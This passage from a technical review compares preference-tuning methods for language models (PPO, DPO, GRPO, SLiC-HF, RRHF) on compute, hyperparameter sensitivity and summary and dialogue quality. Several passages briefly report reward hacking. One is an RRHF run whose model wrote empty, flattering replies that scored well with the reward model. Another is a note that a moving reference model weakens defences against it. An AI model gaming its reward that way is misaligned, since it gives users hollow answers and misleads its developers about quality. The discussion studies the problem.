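Removing the value network cut the computing time for reinforcement learning by nearly half, and GRPO used only 10% more than the method that mixes fixed and fresh responses. DPO peaked at 84.7% in the paper's evaluation, and longer training did not improve it. With more computing time, Ultra-DPO reached 85.9% after 22.30 GPU-hours and 87.8% by the end of training.

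Other papers report larger gaps. In *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for the later stages of training, PPO took about 28 hours on two servers and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much server time. *Tulu 3* reports that PPO scored slightly lower on average, but was untuned and might improve with more tuning or computation. Most of its preference experiments used DPO because each new attempt with a reward model and PPO took more resources. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), DPO on 10,000 pairs took 2.0 A100-hours, and REINFORCE++, a reinforcement learning method without a value network, took 6.5.

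Online and iterative DPO lose much of offline DPO's time advantage over PPO. Zhang and colleagues' three rounds of iterative DPO took 2.9 times as long as offline DPO, which is close to PPO's ratio in the table above, although the experiments are too different for a direct comparison. Generating and labelling responses takes most of the time. In *S-SPPO* (2026), it took 49 of the roughly 66 minutes in one round of iterative training on Llama 3 8B, while updating the policy took 16.

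The largest documented runs of this kind trained Apertus 1.5, a pair of fully open Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*). Online DPO used 24 servers for the smaller model, including eight for the judge, and 144 for the larger one, including 16 for the judge. Both runs finished in under 12 hours. Each server had four GPUs, so the runs took at most about 1,150 and 6,900 GPU-hours. The team sampled 12 responses per prompt for the smaller model but only eight for the larger one, because generation at that size took so much compute.

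Making a fixed dataset also takes compute. For the offline stage of the 70-billion-parameter model, the Apertus team had 24 models of up to 675 billion parameters answer about 260,000 prompts, and a 235-billion-parameter judge scored the 6.2 million responses. The online run of the smaller model needed about 2.9 million responses. But a developer can reuse a fixed dataset for any number of runs, and others can download it. *Less Data, Better Alignment* reports a smaller example, in which its own method took 13.2 A100-hours to generate and score responses and 0.6 hours to train on them. The method had the shortest training time in the comparison but used the most compute overall.

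### What a developer has to set

A training run that uses little compute is an advantage only if tuning doesn't take dozens of runs. The table lists the settings used in two published studies. The PPO and DPO columns come from Xu and colleagues' 2024 experiments on dialogue and programming, and the SLiC-HF column comes from Zhao and colleagues.

| | PPO | DPO | SLiC-HF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 10^−5 for the policy, 5 × 10^−6 for the value network | 10^−6 | 10^−5 |
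| Constraint or margin | Beta = 0.1 | Beta = 0.1 | Delta = 1, plus lambda |
| Batch size | 512 responses, split into 4 parts | Chosen by a sweep | 32 |
| Passes through the data | 5 for dialogue, 16 for code | 2 for dialogue, 1 for code | Until a chosen checkpoint |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, top 200 tokens, length limit of 256 or 1,024 tokens | None | Sample-and-rank only: 8 samples, temperature 0.7, top 40 tokens |
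| Credit and stability | Lambda = 1, discount = 1, clipping of ratios and reward scores, normalised advantages and values | None | None |
| Other models to train first | Reward model | None | Sample-and-rank only: ranking model |

Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and the discount factor can make later rewards count for less. All three methods also start from an SFT model, which has its own settings.

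PPO has the longest list of settings, but many of them rarely need changing. Dropping the value network, as GRPO does, shortens the list only slightly. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained models with both methods, and the settings it lists for them differ only in that PPO has a learning rate for the value network and GRPO has the number of responses per prompt.

### How much PPO depends on its settings

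Xu and colleagues measured the effect of a few of these choices by adding one technique at a time to a basic version of PPO. Their main test was APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty, and the policy was a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model. It received a reward of 10 for a program that passed all the tests and 0 otherwise, so errors in a learned reward model could not affect the results. The table shows the share of problems that the policy solved in at least one of five attempts. The last column shows the average score that a separate 7-billion-parameter model, trained on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, received from a reward model not used in training.

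| | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 0.532 |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.706 |
| With advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 0.716 |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.716 |
| With a moving reference model as well | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 0.718 |

Basic PPO solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the model it started from. Normalising the advantages, the whitening step described earlier, only brought it back to the starting level. Larger batches and a reference model that slowly follows the policy produced the gains over SFT on these problems. A researcher who stopped at the second or third row could have concluded that PPO doesn't work on code.

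On dialogue, the same basic version of PPO achieved almost all of the improvement, and the three techniques together added 0.012. The amount of tuning PPO needs therefore depends heavily on the task. Batch size probably matters so much on hard programming problems because most rewards there are zero, so a small batch may contain few successes to learn from.

Because Xu and colleagues added the techniques in a fixed order, the table doesn't show what each would contribute alone. The moving reference model is a running average of the policy's parameters, so the KL penalty limits how fast the policy changes but no longer ties it to the starting model. This is fairly safe in programming when tests check every answer, but with a learned reward model it weakens a defence against reward hacking.

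### Whether DPO needs tuning

Rafailov and colleagues wrote that DPO matched or beat PPO "with almost no tuning of hyperparameters", and they did not seriously try to tune beta on summaries. Xu and colleagues' results support the claim that DPO needs little tuning, but only over a narrow range of beta, from 0.05 to 0.2. On the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, DPO's score stayed between 0.597 and 0.611, while PPO's fell from 0.720 to 0.629 at the highest setting. On APPS, with a 13-billion-parameter model, DPO's results differed by less than 0.6 percentage points across the same range.

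By Lambert's account, the DPO paper came out in May 2023, but people took until about the autumn to find data and settings that worked. Models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made the method popular. His account is compatible with that of Rafailov and colleagues, who tested models of up to 6 billion parameters on film reviews, summaries and single-turn dialogue, whereas the models Lambert mentions were general assistants. The search he describes also included finding suitable data, and no choice of beta can make up for unsuitable pairs.

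In the Apertus team's sweeps for a general assistant, the learning rate and beta had to be in the right range, but results hardly changed within it. Xu, Turki and colleagues ran standard DPO 60 times on the previous 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, with every combination of four learning rates, five betas and three batch sizes. The best run raised the average score over 16 tests from 47.8% to 51.9%, using a learning rate of 5 × 10^−7, a beta of 0.05 and a batch size of 512. The ten best runs were within 0.5 points of one another. Nine of them had a learning rate of 5 × 10^−7 or 10^−6, none had a beta of 0.5 or more, and all three batch sizes appeared among them.

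Scores on individual tests varied widely among those ten runs, however. The win rate on AlpacaEval ranged from 31.4% to 44.4%, and the score on ToxiGen, a test concerning hateful language, ranged from 56.8% to 73.6%. The starting model had scored 78.5% on ToxiGen. Two settings with the same average score can therefore produce noticeably different assistants, so a developer who cares about one ability has to check it separately.

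Changing the loss requires a new hyperparameter search. For length-normalised DPO, the team tried 16 combinations of beta and learning rate, and six of them failed to improve on the starting model. The best combination, a beta of 25 and a learning rate of 10^−6, raised the average score by 5.5 points. Because this loss uses per-token averages, a beta of 25 on 500-token responses matches a beta of 25/500 = 0.05 in standard DPO. The learning rate of 10^−6 improved the model only at a beta of 25, the highest in the grid, so tuning either setting alone would have been misleading. Betas of 50 and 100, outside the grid, gave smaller gains. Online DPO worked best with a learning rate of 5 × 10^−6, five times the offline value.

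Those online settings failed on a 70-billion-parameter model. Its average response shrank from 280 to 160 tokens, and its scores fell from 60.5 to 44.3 on coding and from 27.2 to 20.7 on mathematics. A learning rate of 2 × 10^−6 with a beta of 0.25 or 0.35 avoided these declines and raised the overall average score from 46.3 to about 49. Sweeps on a small model are therefore useful for finding a starting point, but at least a few trials are necessary at the final size, where each one takes the most compute.

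Such searches can take more computing time than DPO saves over PPO. At about 18.7 GPU-hours per run, as in the *Ultra-DPO* experiments, a grid of 60 DPO runs would take about 1,120 GPU-hours, as much as 19 PPO runs. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports that its experiments on five Qwen3 models with one preference dataset took 9,326 H100-hours, from 644 for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 3,423 for the largest (14 billion). These totals exclude SFT and failed jobs. Evaluating the trained models took more than a quarter of the total time, and for the smallest model it took longer than training. Few developers need a search this thorough, but any fair comparison of computing time has to include evaluation, which takes just as long when the loss requires less compute.

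### What beta controls

Beta and the learning rate interact partly because beta multiplies DPO's whole gradient, as well as affecting how soon a pair's weight fades. Each pair starts with a weight of 0.5, so the loss initially pushes the two log-likelihoods apart with a gradient of size beta/2 on each. Reducing beta from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore makes the first gradients ten times smaller. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, confirmed this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the size of the initial gradient divided by beta varied by only about 2% across a twentyfold range of beta.

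This complicates the usual advice that a lower beta lets the policy move further from the reference model. Suppose that training in effect stops once the force on a pair falls below some small threshold tau, because noise or the end of the run hides anything weaker. The difference between the changes in the two log-likelihoods then reaches

log(beta/tau − 1) / beta,

provided that beta is more than twice tau. Below that, the force is too weak from the start and the policy barely moves. With a tau of 0.0006, close to Kruzhilov's estimate for his experiment, the formula gives these values:

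| Beta | Predicted difference between the changes |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.003 | 462 |
| 0.01 | 275 |
| 0.1 | 51 |

The general pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. In the experiment, the policy also moved furthest from the reference model at an intermediate beta. Its KL divergence was 0.83 per token at a beta of 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01, and the policy stayed close to the reference when beta was much smaller.

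The DPO loss is also a poor guide for choosing between runs with different betas. It depends only on beta times the difference between the changes in the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. A difference of 30 with a beta of 0.01 and a difference of 15 with a beta of 0.02 both give a loss of 0.554, although the first policy has moved twice as far. Kruzhilov trained two models on UltraFeedback, one with a beta of 0.01 and the other with a beta of 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their loss curves were almost identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three and their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by about 14 points. A developer who sweeps beta should therefore compare the runs by KL divergence and win rate.

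Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by beta and subtracting a constant, which leaves the best policy unchanged but separates beta from the size of the updates. He doesn't expect this to beat ordinary DPO with a well-chosen learning rate, and he found no significant difference in quality in his tests. His main experiments used plain gradient descent, while most developers use Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimizers rescale each update by the typical size of recent gradients, which cancels much of beta's effect on step size. With them, the weak updates appeared only at betas far below the usual 0.05 to 0.5. Losses at different betas are still hard to compare with any optimizer, because that problem comes from the loss formula.

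## Which method gives better summaries

Researchers have tried SLiC-HF, DPO, PPO and several newer methods on Reddit TL;DR, and human raters have compared some of the results. The tests use different starting models and judges, and some teams took more care over PPO than others. These differences can change a score by 20 points, more than most of the gaps between methods.

### SLiC-HF against OpenAI's stored summaries

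Zhao and colleagues had crowdworkers compare OpenAI's published summaries from a 6-billion-parameter PPO model with summaries from their own 770-million-parameter T5 model, trained with sample-and-rank. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The workers also rated every summary from 1 to 5.

| T5 model | OpenAI model | Preference | Average quality | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
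| SFT only | SFT only | 56% to 44% | 3.59 and 3.48 | 23.7 and 24.6 |
| SLiC-HF with the reward model | PPO | 56% to 44% | 3.78 and 3.70 | 38.4 and 33.0 |
| SLiC-HF with the ranking model | PPO | 66% to 34%, significant | 3.85 and 3.61 | 36.9 and 33.0 |

Before preference training, the T5 SFT model already led the other SFT model 56% to 44%, though that lead could be due to chance. SLiC-HF with the reward model led PPO by the same margin, so the two methods seem to have improved their starting models by about the same amount.

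The version of SLiC-HF with the ranking model did better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. If the workers judged 100 posts, as in the earlier four-way test, sampling error alone would be about 9 percentage points either way. A test of that size couldn't reliably distinguish the two versions.

SLiC-HF's summaries were also 12% to 16% longer than PPO's. When Zhao and colleagues grouped the summaries by length relative to the human reference, SLiC-HF and PPO did about equally well. Much of the 66% may therefore reflect a preference for summaries that contain more.

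The models also differ in architecture. T5 processes the post with one part of the network and generates the summary with another, while OpenAI's model uses a single stack of layers for both. SLiC-HF's ranking model had 11 billion parameters and OpenAI's reward model had 6 billion, although their accuracy on human preference pairs was similar. But OpenAI's baseline was carefully tuned, with separate searches for good settings for SFT, reward modelling and PPO. Matching a tuned model eight times the size at equal summary length is a strong result for SLiC-HF, but it isn't evidence that the method is better than PPO.

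### DPO against PPO from the same starting model

Rafailov and colleagues removed the mismatch between models by training DPO and PPO from the same SFT version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They used GPT-4 to compare each system's summaries with the human references at sampling temperatures from 0 to 1. DPO won about 61% of comparisons at a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. PPO won about 57% at that temperature, which was its best.

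PPO's summaries got much worse as the temperature rose, until they were no better than those of GPT-J without fine-tuning. DPO's quality held up better. Setting the temperature to 0 avoids the problem, but a developer who wants several different summaries of a post cannot do that.

Further SFT on the chosen summaries did not significantly improve on the starting model. Best-of-N sampling, which draws many summaries from the SFT model and returns the one with the highest reward, had a lower maximum win rate than DPO. Best-of-N uses a reward model but not PPO, so poor PPO optimisation may not be the only reason the reward-model methods did worse than DPO. The reward model, or the limited range of summaries the SFT model could produce, may also have limited the results.

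Rafailov and colleagues then tested both policies on news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset without further training. At a temperature of 0, DPO's summaries beat the references in 36% of GPT-4's comparisons, and PPO's did so in 26%. At 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. DPO kept its lead on this unfamiliar text even though PPO had been trained on extra Reddit posts without preference labels. But both policies lost to the references most of the time, and nobody checked GPT-4's judgements of news summaries against people's.

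### How far to trust GPT-4 as the judge

Rafailov and colleagues did run such a check for the Reddit summaries. They first wrote two prompts for GPT-4. In the simple prompt, they asked which summary better covers the most important points of the post. In the concise prompt, they added that a summary should leave out unimportant details and be "both precise and concise". With the simple prompt, GPT-4 chose long, repetitive summaries more often than people did, so they used the concise prompt for the main results.

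Volunteers then compared three systems with PPO at a temperature of 0. The table shows how often each system won and how often two judges agreed about a pair.

| System compared with PPO | Wins, people | Wins, GPT-4 concise | Wins, GPT-4 simple | Agreement, GPT-4 concise and people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 58% | 54% | 47% | 67% | 65% |
| SFT, temperature 0.25 | 43% | 32% | 27% | 79% | – |
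| PPO, temperature 1 | 17% | 12% | 13% | 85% | 87% |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, which is the usual argument for using it as a judge. But on the same task, DPO beat PPO with GPT-4's concise prompt and lost with the simple one. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 favours longer and more repetitive summaries, so PPO's summaries were probably longer or more repetitive than DPO's.

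A judge can also agree with people on most pairs and still be systematically wrong. In the comparison of SFT with PPO, GPT-4 and the volunteers disagreed on 21% of pairs, and GPT-4's win rate for SFT was 11 points lower than the volunteers', so GPT-4 must have favoured PPO in about 16 of every 21 disagreements. Random errors would have largely cancelled out. GPT-4 therefore overstated how much PPO had improved on SFT, and a gap of a few points between two methods could come from the judge alone.

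The human evidence in DPO's favour is more convincing than the automatic evidence, but still modest. With 272 responses, a win rate of 58% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 64%, and the true interval is somewhat wider because several volunteers judged some of the same pairs. The automatic results are consistent with one another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, win rates of 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO against the same references imply that DPO should beat PPO about 54% of the time, which matches the GPT-4 result with the concise prompt.

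### Whether the PPO baseline was strong

A small win over PPO is weak evidence for the method if the PPO run was poor. The run in the GPT-J experiment may have been weak, since volunteers preferred its summaries to those of its own starting model only 57% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI reported win rates against reference summaries of 61% for their small PPO model and 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates imply that PPO would beat the larger SFT model about 67% of the time. OpenAI's labellers had more training than the volunteers, so the two studies aren't strictly comparable, but PPO seems to have achieved less in the GPT-J experiment.

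Huang and colleagues got strong results from PPO by carefully reproducing OpenAI's pipeline. Their best 6.9-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries nearly 80% of the time, and both their 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models outperformed a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. They used a single learning rate throughout and repeated each run with four random seeds, so the result didn't depend on an extensive search for settings.

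The difference between 80% and 57% exaggerates the weakness of the earlier baseline. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge and adapted the concise prompt. They asked for accuracy, coverage and coherence but dropped the statement that a good summary is concise. The win rate also rose with the length of the summary. PPO still beat SFT among summaries of similar relative length, so its improvement was real, but GPT-4 with the concise prompt might not have given it 80%.

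A fairer comparison comes from Ahmadian and colleagues, who also used GPT-4 as the judge and started from Pythia 6.9B. Their PPO policy won 67.6% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and their DPO policy won 66.6%. These scores are 10.6 points higher for PPO and 5.6 points higher for DPO than in the GPT-J experiment. If the change of model and judging set-up helped both methods equally, PPO's additional 5-point gain would come from a better PPO run, enough to erase DPO's original lead.

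Huang and colleagues also trained DPO on the same pairs, in the same order, and with the same learning rate as their reward models. DPO's implicit reward ranked held-out pairs less accurately than the reward model did at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. They suspect that DPO's task is harder because a reward model can change its score through one new output layer, while DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens. The reward model's higher accuracy gives a well-run PPO program a better training signal. But Huang and colleagues reported no win rates for DPO, so their results don't show which method writes better summaries.

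### Better samples against a better loss

Ahmadian and colleagues' experiment is more informative about the newer online methods than about PPO. It included reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), which samples several responses from the current policy and trains the policy to imitate the best one. Every method in the table except DPO uses fresh samples and the same reward model.

| Method | Win rate against references |
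|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples per prompt | 77.9% |
| RLOO, two samples per prompt | 74.2% |
| RAFT, four samples per prompt | 73.2% |
| RAFT, two samples per prompt | 72.1% |
| REINFORCE with an average-reward baseline | 70.7% |
| PPO | 67.6% |
| DPO | 66.6% |

With about 1,000 test posts, each win rate has a sampling error of about 3 points either way, so PPO and DPO performed about equally well. RLOO's lead of 11.3 points over DPO is much too large to be chance. Swamy and colleagues improved DPO by 10 to 12 points on the same dataset by using fresh samples, which could account for nearly all of RLOO's lead. But PPO also used fresh samples and gained almost nothing from them in this test. Ahmadian and colleagues didn't report the lengths of the summaries. If the reward model favoured longer summaries, it could have helped every method that trained on its scores.

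Liu and colleagues tested a less compute-intensive way to improve the samples. They compared DPO trained on the fixed human pairs with DPO trained on pairs from their rejection sampling method. The policy was the 770-million-parameter T5 model, and PaLM 2-L compared its summaries with the references.

| Training pairs for DPO | Win rate, PaLM 2-L | Chosen as best by people | Average quality, people |
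|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human pairs | 67.7% | 21% | 3.84 |
| Samples from the SFT model | 69.0% | 10% | 3.74 |
| Samples selected by rejection sampling | 71.9% | 48% | 4.02 |

When people chose the best of three summaries of the same post, they picked rejection sampling more than twice as often as ordinary DPO, although the two differed by only 4 points with PaLM 2-L as the judge. As with the SLiC variant, only the automatic judge ranked plain SFT samples above the fixed pairs. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, the win rates judged by PaLM 2-L were 85.0% for the fixed pairs and 86.0% for rejection sampling. Rejection sampling may therefore help less with a larger model, but no human raters checked that result. The comparison did not include PPO.

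Results from imitating the best sample hint that freshness matters. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, one round of imitation on samples from the SFT model reached 53.8%, 14 points below DPO. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiment, repeated imitation of fresh samples with the same loss beat DPO by 6.6 points. The two studies also used different models and judges, so freshness may not explain the whole difference.

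Liu and colleagues also compared DPO and SLiC directly. On the fixed human pairs, DPO scored 67.7% and the original SLiC loss scored 60.5% with PaLM 2-L as the judge. The team's reward model, a smaller PaLM 2-S trained on the same human choices, ranked SLiC higher, at 79.8% against 76.1% for DPO. Measuring SLiC's log-likelihoods against the reference model removed most of the disagreement. That version scored within about 1.6 points of DPO on every set of pairs with both judges.

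*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* includes a formula that helps to explain this closeness. Let the gap be the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-likelihoods. Near the start of training, any loss in this family is approximately

constant − a × average gap + b × average squared gap.

The a term widens the gap and the b term limits how far it widens. For DPO, a is beta/2 and b is beta²/8, while the hinge loss has no b term until a pair reaches its margin. Liu and colleagues used a beta of 0.05 in the loss, and at that value a gap of 4 reduces DPO's gradient by only 10%. The two losses therefore train the policy in much the same way until the gaps become large.

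Rejection sampling draws its candidates from the starting model, while Guo and colleagues' online AI feedback draws them from the current policy. The labels in online AI feedback come from a language model, so an automatic win rate from a similar model would be weak evidence that the method works. Human ratings therefore matter even more for such methods than for DPO on a fixed dataset.

### Five methods on Reddit posts and news

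Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested newer models and more methods in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on the Reddit preference data with DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO. GPT-5-nano then compared the models' summaries of Reddit posts and CNN/DailyMail articles against human references. The table gives Llama's win rates when SFT and preference training both used only Reddit data.

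| Training | Reddit | News | Change from SFT, Reddit | Change from SFT, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.6% | 36.1% | – | – |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | +30.3 | +22.0 |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | +21.5 | +15.0 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | +3.0 | +22.7 |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | +1.4 | −0.8 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.3 | +23.6 |

DPO's win rate on news summaries was within 2 points of GRPO's and PPO's. Its win rate fell further from Reddit to news, by 31.8 points compared with GRPO's 3.8, because it did so much better on Reddit. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from these drops that offline methods specialise too much in their training domain, but the comparison is misleading because a method that learned nothing from the Reddit preferences could easily show a small drop.

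The PPO run also seems to have gone wrong. It made the Reddit summaries worse than those of the SFT model it started from, whereas Huang and colleagues and Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO or related methods improved on the SFT model. Karouzos and colleagues partly blame PPO's instability. GRPO gained only 3 points on Reddit, so DPO's lead of 27 points may come as much from weak online runs as from a strong DPO run.

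The OLMo results give little support to the idea that GRPO avoids specialisation. After SFT on a mixture of Reddit posts and news, followed by preference training on Reddit data, DPO scored 87.8% on Reddit and 66.9% on news, GRPO scored 72.5% and 55.9%, and PPO scored 46.3% and 42.9%. GRPO scored 16.6 points lower on news than on Reddit, close to DPO's drop of 20.9 points, and DPO scored highest in both domains.

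For news, the choice of data mattered more than the choice of method. SFT on the mixture, with no preference training, brought Llama to 57.3%, about as high as DPO trained only on Reddit. The order also mattered. SFT on news and then Reddit gave 56.4% on news, while the reverse order gave 35.2%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that switching to news late damaged the summarising skill learned from Reddit.

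The highest news scores came from training on summaries written by a larger teacher model. For each article, the teacher's summary was the chosen response and the original human summary was the rejected one. Trained on this data, Llama reached 83.4% with SFT alone, 83.0% with KTO, 82.4% with ORPO and 78.5% with DPO. A tenth of the data gave nearly as good results. When the teacher summarised Reddit posts instead, DPO reached only 62.9% on news, so most of the benefit came from training on news rather than from better writing in general.

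The models that earned these scores wrote less varied summaries, a drawback that win rates don't measure. Karouzos and colleagues found that about 10% of the summaries from models trained on the teacher's news data used the same stock frame, beginning with "The article discusses". The teacher used it at nearly the same rate, but it appeared in only about 0.2% of the human references. They also sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and measured how much the meanings differed, with higher scores for more variety. Offline methods trained on the teacher's data scored 0.07 to 0.08, compared with 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. The greater variety from online training is an advantage for a developer who wants several alternative summaries.

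The study's two other tests show the same dependence on data. Training on engineering questions from Reddit forums and testing on cooking questions changed little. Llama's win rate on cooking was 60.1% after SFT and 61.5% after DPO, and these rates fell to 57.1% and 57.6% when the judge penalised answers in an engineer's style. In a safety test that used cybercrime prompts for training and violent ones for testing, the model trained with GRPO gave safe answers 39.5% of the time with a reward model for cybercrime and 95.6% of the time with one that had learned from the teacher's answers about violence. But DPO could undo such gains, lowering OLMo's share of safe answers to the violent prompts from 95.6% after SFT on the teacher's data to 63.1%.

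GPT-5-nano's summary judgements need more caution than GPT-4's in the 2023 experiment. Karouzos and colleagues compared GPT-5-nano with human judges only on the forum questions, using 60 items from each forum, and the two agreed 62% to 80% of the time. The summary win rates also don't correct for length, so a preference for longer text could explain part of DPO's margin on Reddit, where it is largest.

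The table below gathers the main comparisons. Except where it says otherwise, the percentages are win rates against human-written summaries.

| Study | Who won, and by how much | Judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | SLiC-HF with the ranking model over PPO, 66% to 34% head to head | Crowdworkers | Longer summaries; about even at equal length |
| Zhao and colleagues | SLiC-HF with the reward model and PPO level, 56% to 44% head to head | Crowdworkers | Different models; not significant |
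| Rafailov and colleagues | DPO over PPO, 61% to 57% | GPT-4 | PPO run probably weak |
| Rafailov and colleagues | DPO over PPO, 58% to 42% head to head | Volunteers | 272 responses; same PPO run |
| Rafailov and colleagues | DPO over PPO on news, 36% to 26% | GPT-4 | No human check on news |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | PPO and DPO level, 67.6% and 66.6% | GPT-4 | No human ratings |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | RLOO over DPO, 77.9% to 66.6% | GPT-4 | No human ratings or summary lengths |
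| Liu and colleagues | DPO with rejection sampling over ordinary DPO, best of three in 48% of cases against 21% | Crowdworkers | No PPO run |
| Karouzos and colleagues | DPO over GRPO and PPO on Reddit with Llama, 89.9% to 62.6% and 44.3% | GPT-5-nano | PPO fell below SFT |
| Karouzos and colleagues | PPO, GRPO and DPO nearly level on news with Llama, 59.7%, 58.8% and 58.1% | GPT-5-nano | No human check on summaries |
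| Karouzos and colleagues | DPO over GRPO and PPO on news with OLMo, 66.9% to 55.9% and 42.9% | GPT-5-nano | No human check on summaries |

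## Which method gives better dialogue, assistants and code

DPO and carefully run PPO performed about equally well at summarizing Reddit posts. Dialogue results are harder to compare because researchers lack a standard starting model. General assistant and coding tasks also require other abilities, which the two methods affect differently.

### Dialogue

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on the Helpful and Harmless data and tested it on conversations with a single human message. GPT-4 compared each reply with the one people had chosen in the dataset. For PPO, they tried a public model of about 6 billion parameters trained on the same data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat Pythia 2.8B without fine-tuning. The PPO model was probably badly trained or needed a different prompt format, so this result is little evidence about PPO in general.

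They used best-of-128 sampling as a stand-in, on the grounds that it optimises the same reward as PPO. With each method at its best temperature, DPO did as well or better. It was also the only method that beat the chosen replies without generating many candidates per question. But best-of-128 sampling can move the output from the SFT model by a KL divergence of at most

log(128) − 127/128 ≈ 3.9,

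while PPO can move further, which may improve the replies or lead to reward hacking. The test therefore shows that DPO works on dialogue, but it doesn't compare DPO with PPO.

Xu and colleagues ran that comparison in 2024, starting from Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 compared pairs of replies to 100 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the verdict changed with the order. Four people also judged each pair in the direct comparisons between PPO and DPO.

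| Comparison | Judge | First wins | Tie | Second wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and DPO | GPT-4 | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| PPO and DPO | People | 45% | 26% | 29% |
| PPO and iterative DPO | GPT-4 | 36% | 36% | 28% |
| PPO and iterative DPO | People | 38% | 29% | 33% |
| PPO and the chosen replies | GPT-4 | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| DPO and the chosen replies | GPT-4 | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| RRHF and the chosen replies | GPT-4 | 28% | 33% | 39% |

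Both people and GPT-4 ranked PPO first, but the sample is small. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 42 to 30 would occur by chance about one time in five. DPO and PPO also did almost equally well against the chosen replies. The human judgements strengthen the case for PPO somewhat, although people and GPT-4 agreed on only about 60% of pairs.

The gap was wider when measured with a reward model not used in training, which gave average scores of 0.532 to the SFT model, 0.611 to DPO, 0.678 to iterative DPO and 0.718 to PPO. PPO's gain over SFT was more than twice DPO's, and iterative DPO, which uses fresh samples, closed over half of the gap between DPO and PPO. However, two reward models can share biases, so a policy trained against one may also score too well on the other. The judges' direct comparisons are better evidence of quality, and they suggest a modest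 lead for PPO.

Narrower preference data also hurt DPO more than PPO. Training on only one helpfulness subset of the dataset lowered DPO's score to 0.544, barely above SFT, and PPO's to 0.602. On a separate safety dataset, as described earlier, PPO was much more helpful than iterative DPO at the same level of safety.

### Why RRHF won one test and lost another

The finding that RRHF lost to the chosen replies contradicts the result in RRHF's own paper. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues trained Alpaca 7B on the same dataset and had crowdworkers compare 100 pairs of replies for each test. RRHF beat the chosen replies 59 to 11, with 30 ties. Against PPO, it won 27, lost 25 and tied 48, and both methods had an average reward of −1.03. However, the PPO baseline used settings published for a different 6-billion-parameter model and had not been tuned for Alpaca.

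The results most likely conflict because of the source of the training responses. RRHF tends to bring a model's average reward close to the average for the best training response to each prompt. When Yuan and colleagues trained on four samples from Alpaca plus the two replies in the dataset, the best responses averaged −0.95 and the trained model reached −1.02. With only the two dataset replies, the best responses averaged −1.28 and the model reached −1.31, whichever of three starting models they used. That is lower than the averages for the chosen replies in the test data (−1.24) and for Alpaca before any preference training (−1.18).

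Xu and colleagues don't say which responses they used for RRHF. If they used only the dataset's pairs, then based on these figures RRHF should lose narrowly to the chosen replies. The loss of 28% to 39% could also be due to chance, but the earlier win of 59 to 11 is too large for chance to explain.

Yuan and colleagues also tried sampling from the current policy. Every 32 steps, they updated the copy of the model that wrote the responses. The reward rose to 0.34, but the model wrote friendly, empty replies full of thanks. A KL penalty stopped this and gave a reward of −0.86, better than PPO's, but it required the reference model that RRHF normally avoids. Direct losses can therefore lead to the same reward hacking as PPO when a reward model scores fresh samples.

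Wombat, a general assistant with 7 billion parameters, was trained on several models' responses to about 46,000 instructions, which ChatGPT had scored. On an 80-question test, Wombat scored 612 points against 574 for a model that had only imitated ChatGPT's responses to the same instructions. In a separate comparison with ChatGPT, it scored 548 against 669. Here, ranking responses improved on imitation alone but didn't bring Wombat up to ChatGPT's level.

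### General assistants

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested PPO against DPO more broadly in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from the SFT version of TÜLU 2 13B, an open assistant built on Llama 2, and trained it with both methods on each of five datasets. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs as DPO and took PPO's prompts from the same data. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, while the Chatbot Arena data had 20,465.

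They tested the models on 11 benchmarks in six areas: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The table gives PPO's score minus DPO's in the four areas where the methods differed most, then each method's average over all six.

| Preference data | Reasoning | Coding | Safety | Truthfulness | DPO average | PPO average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
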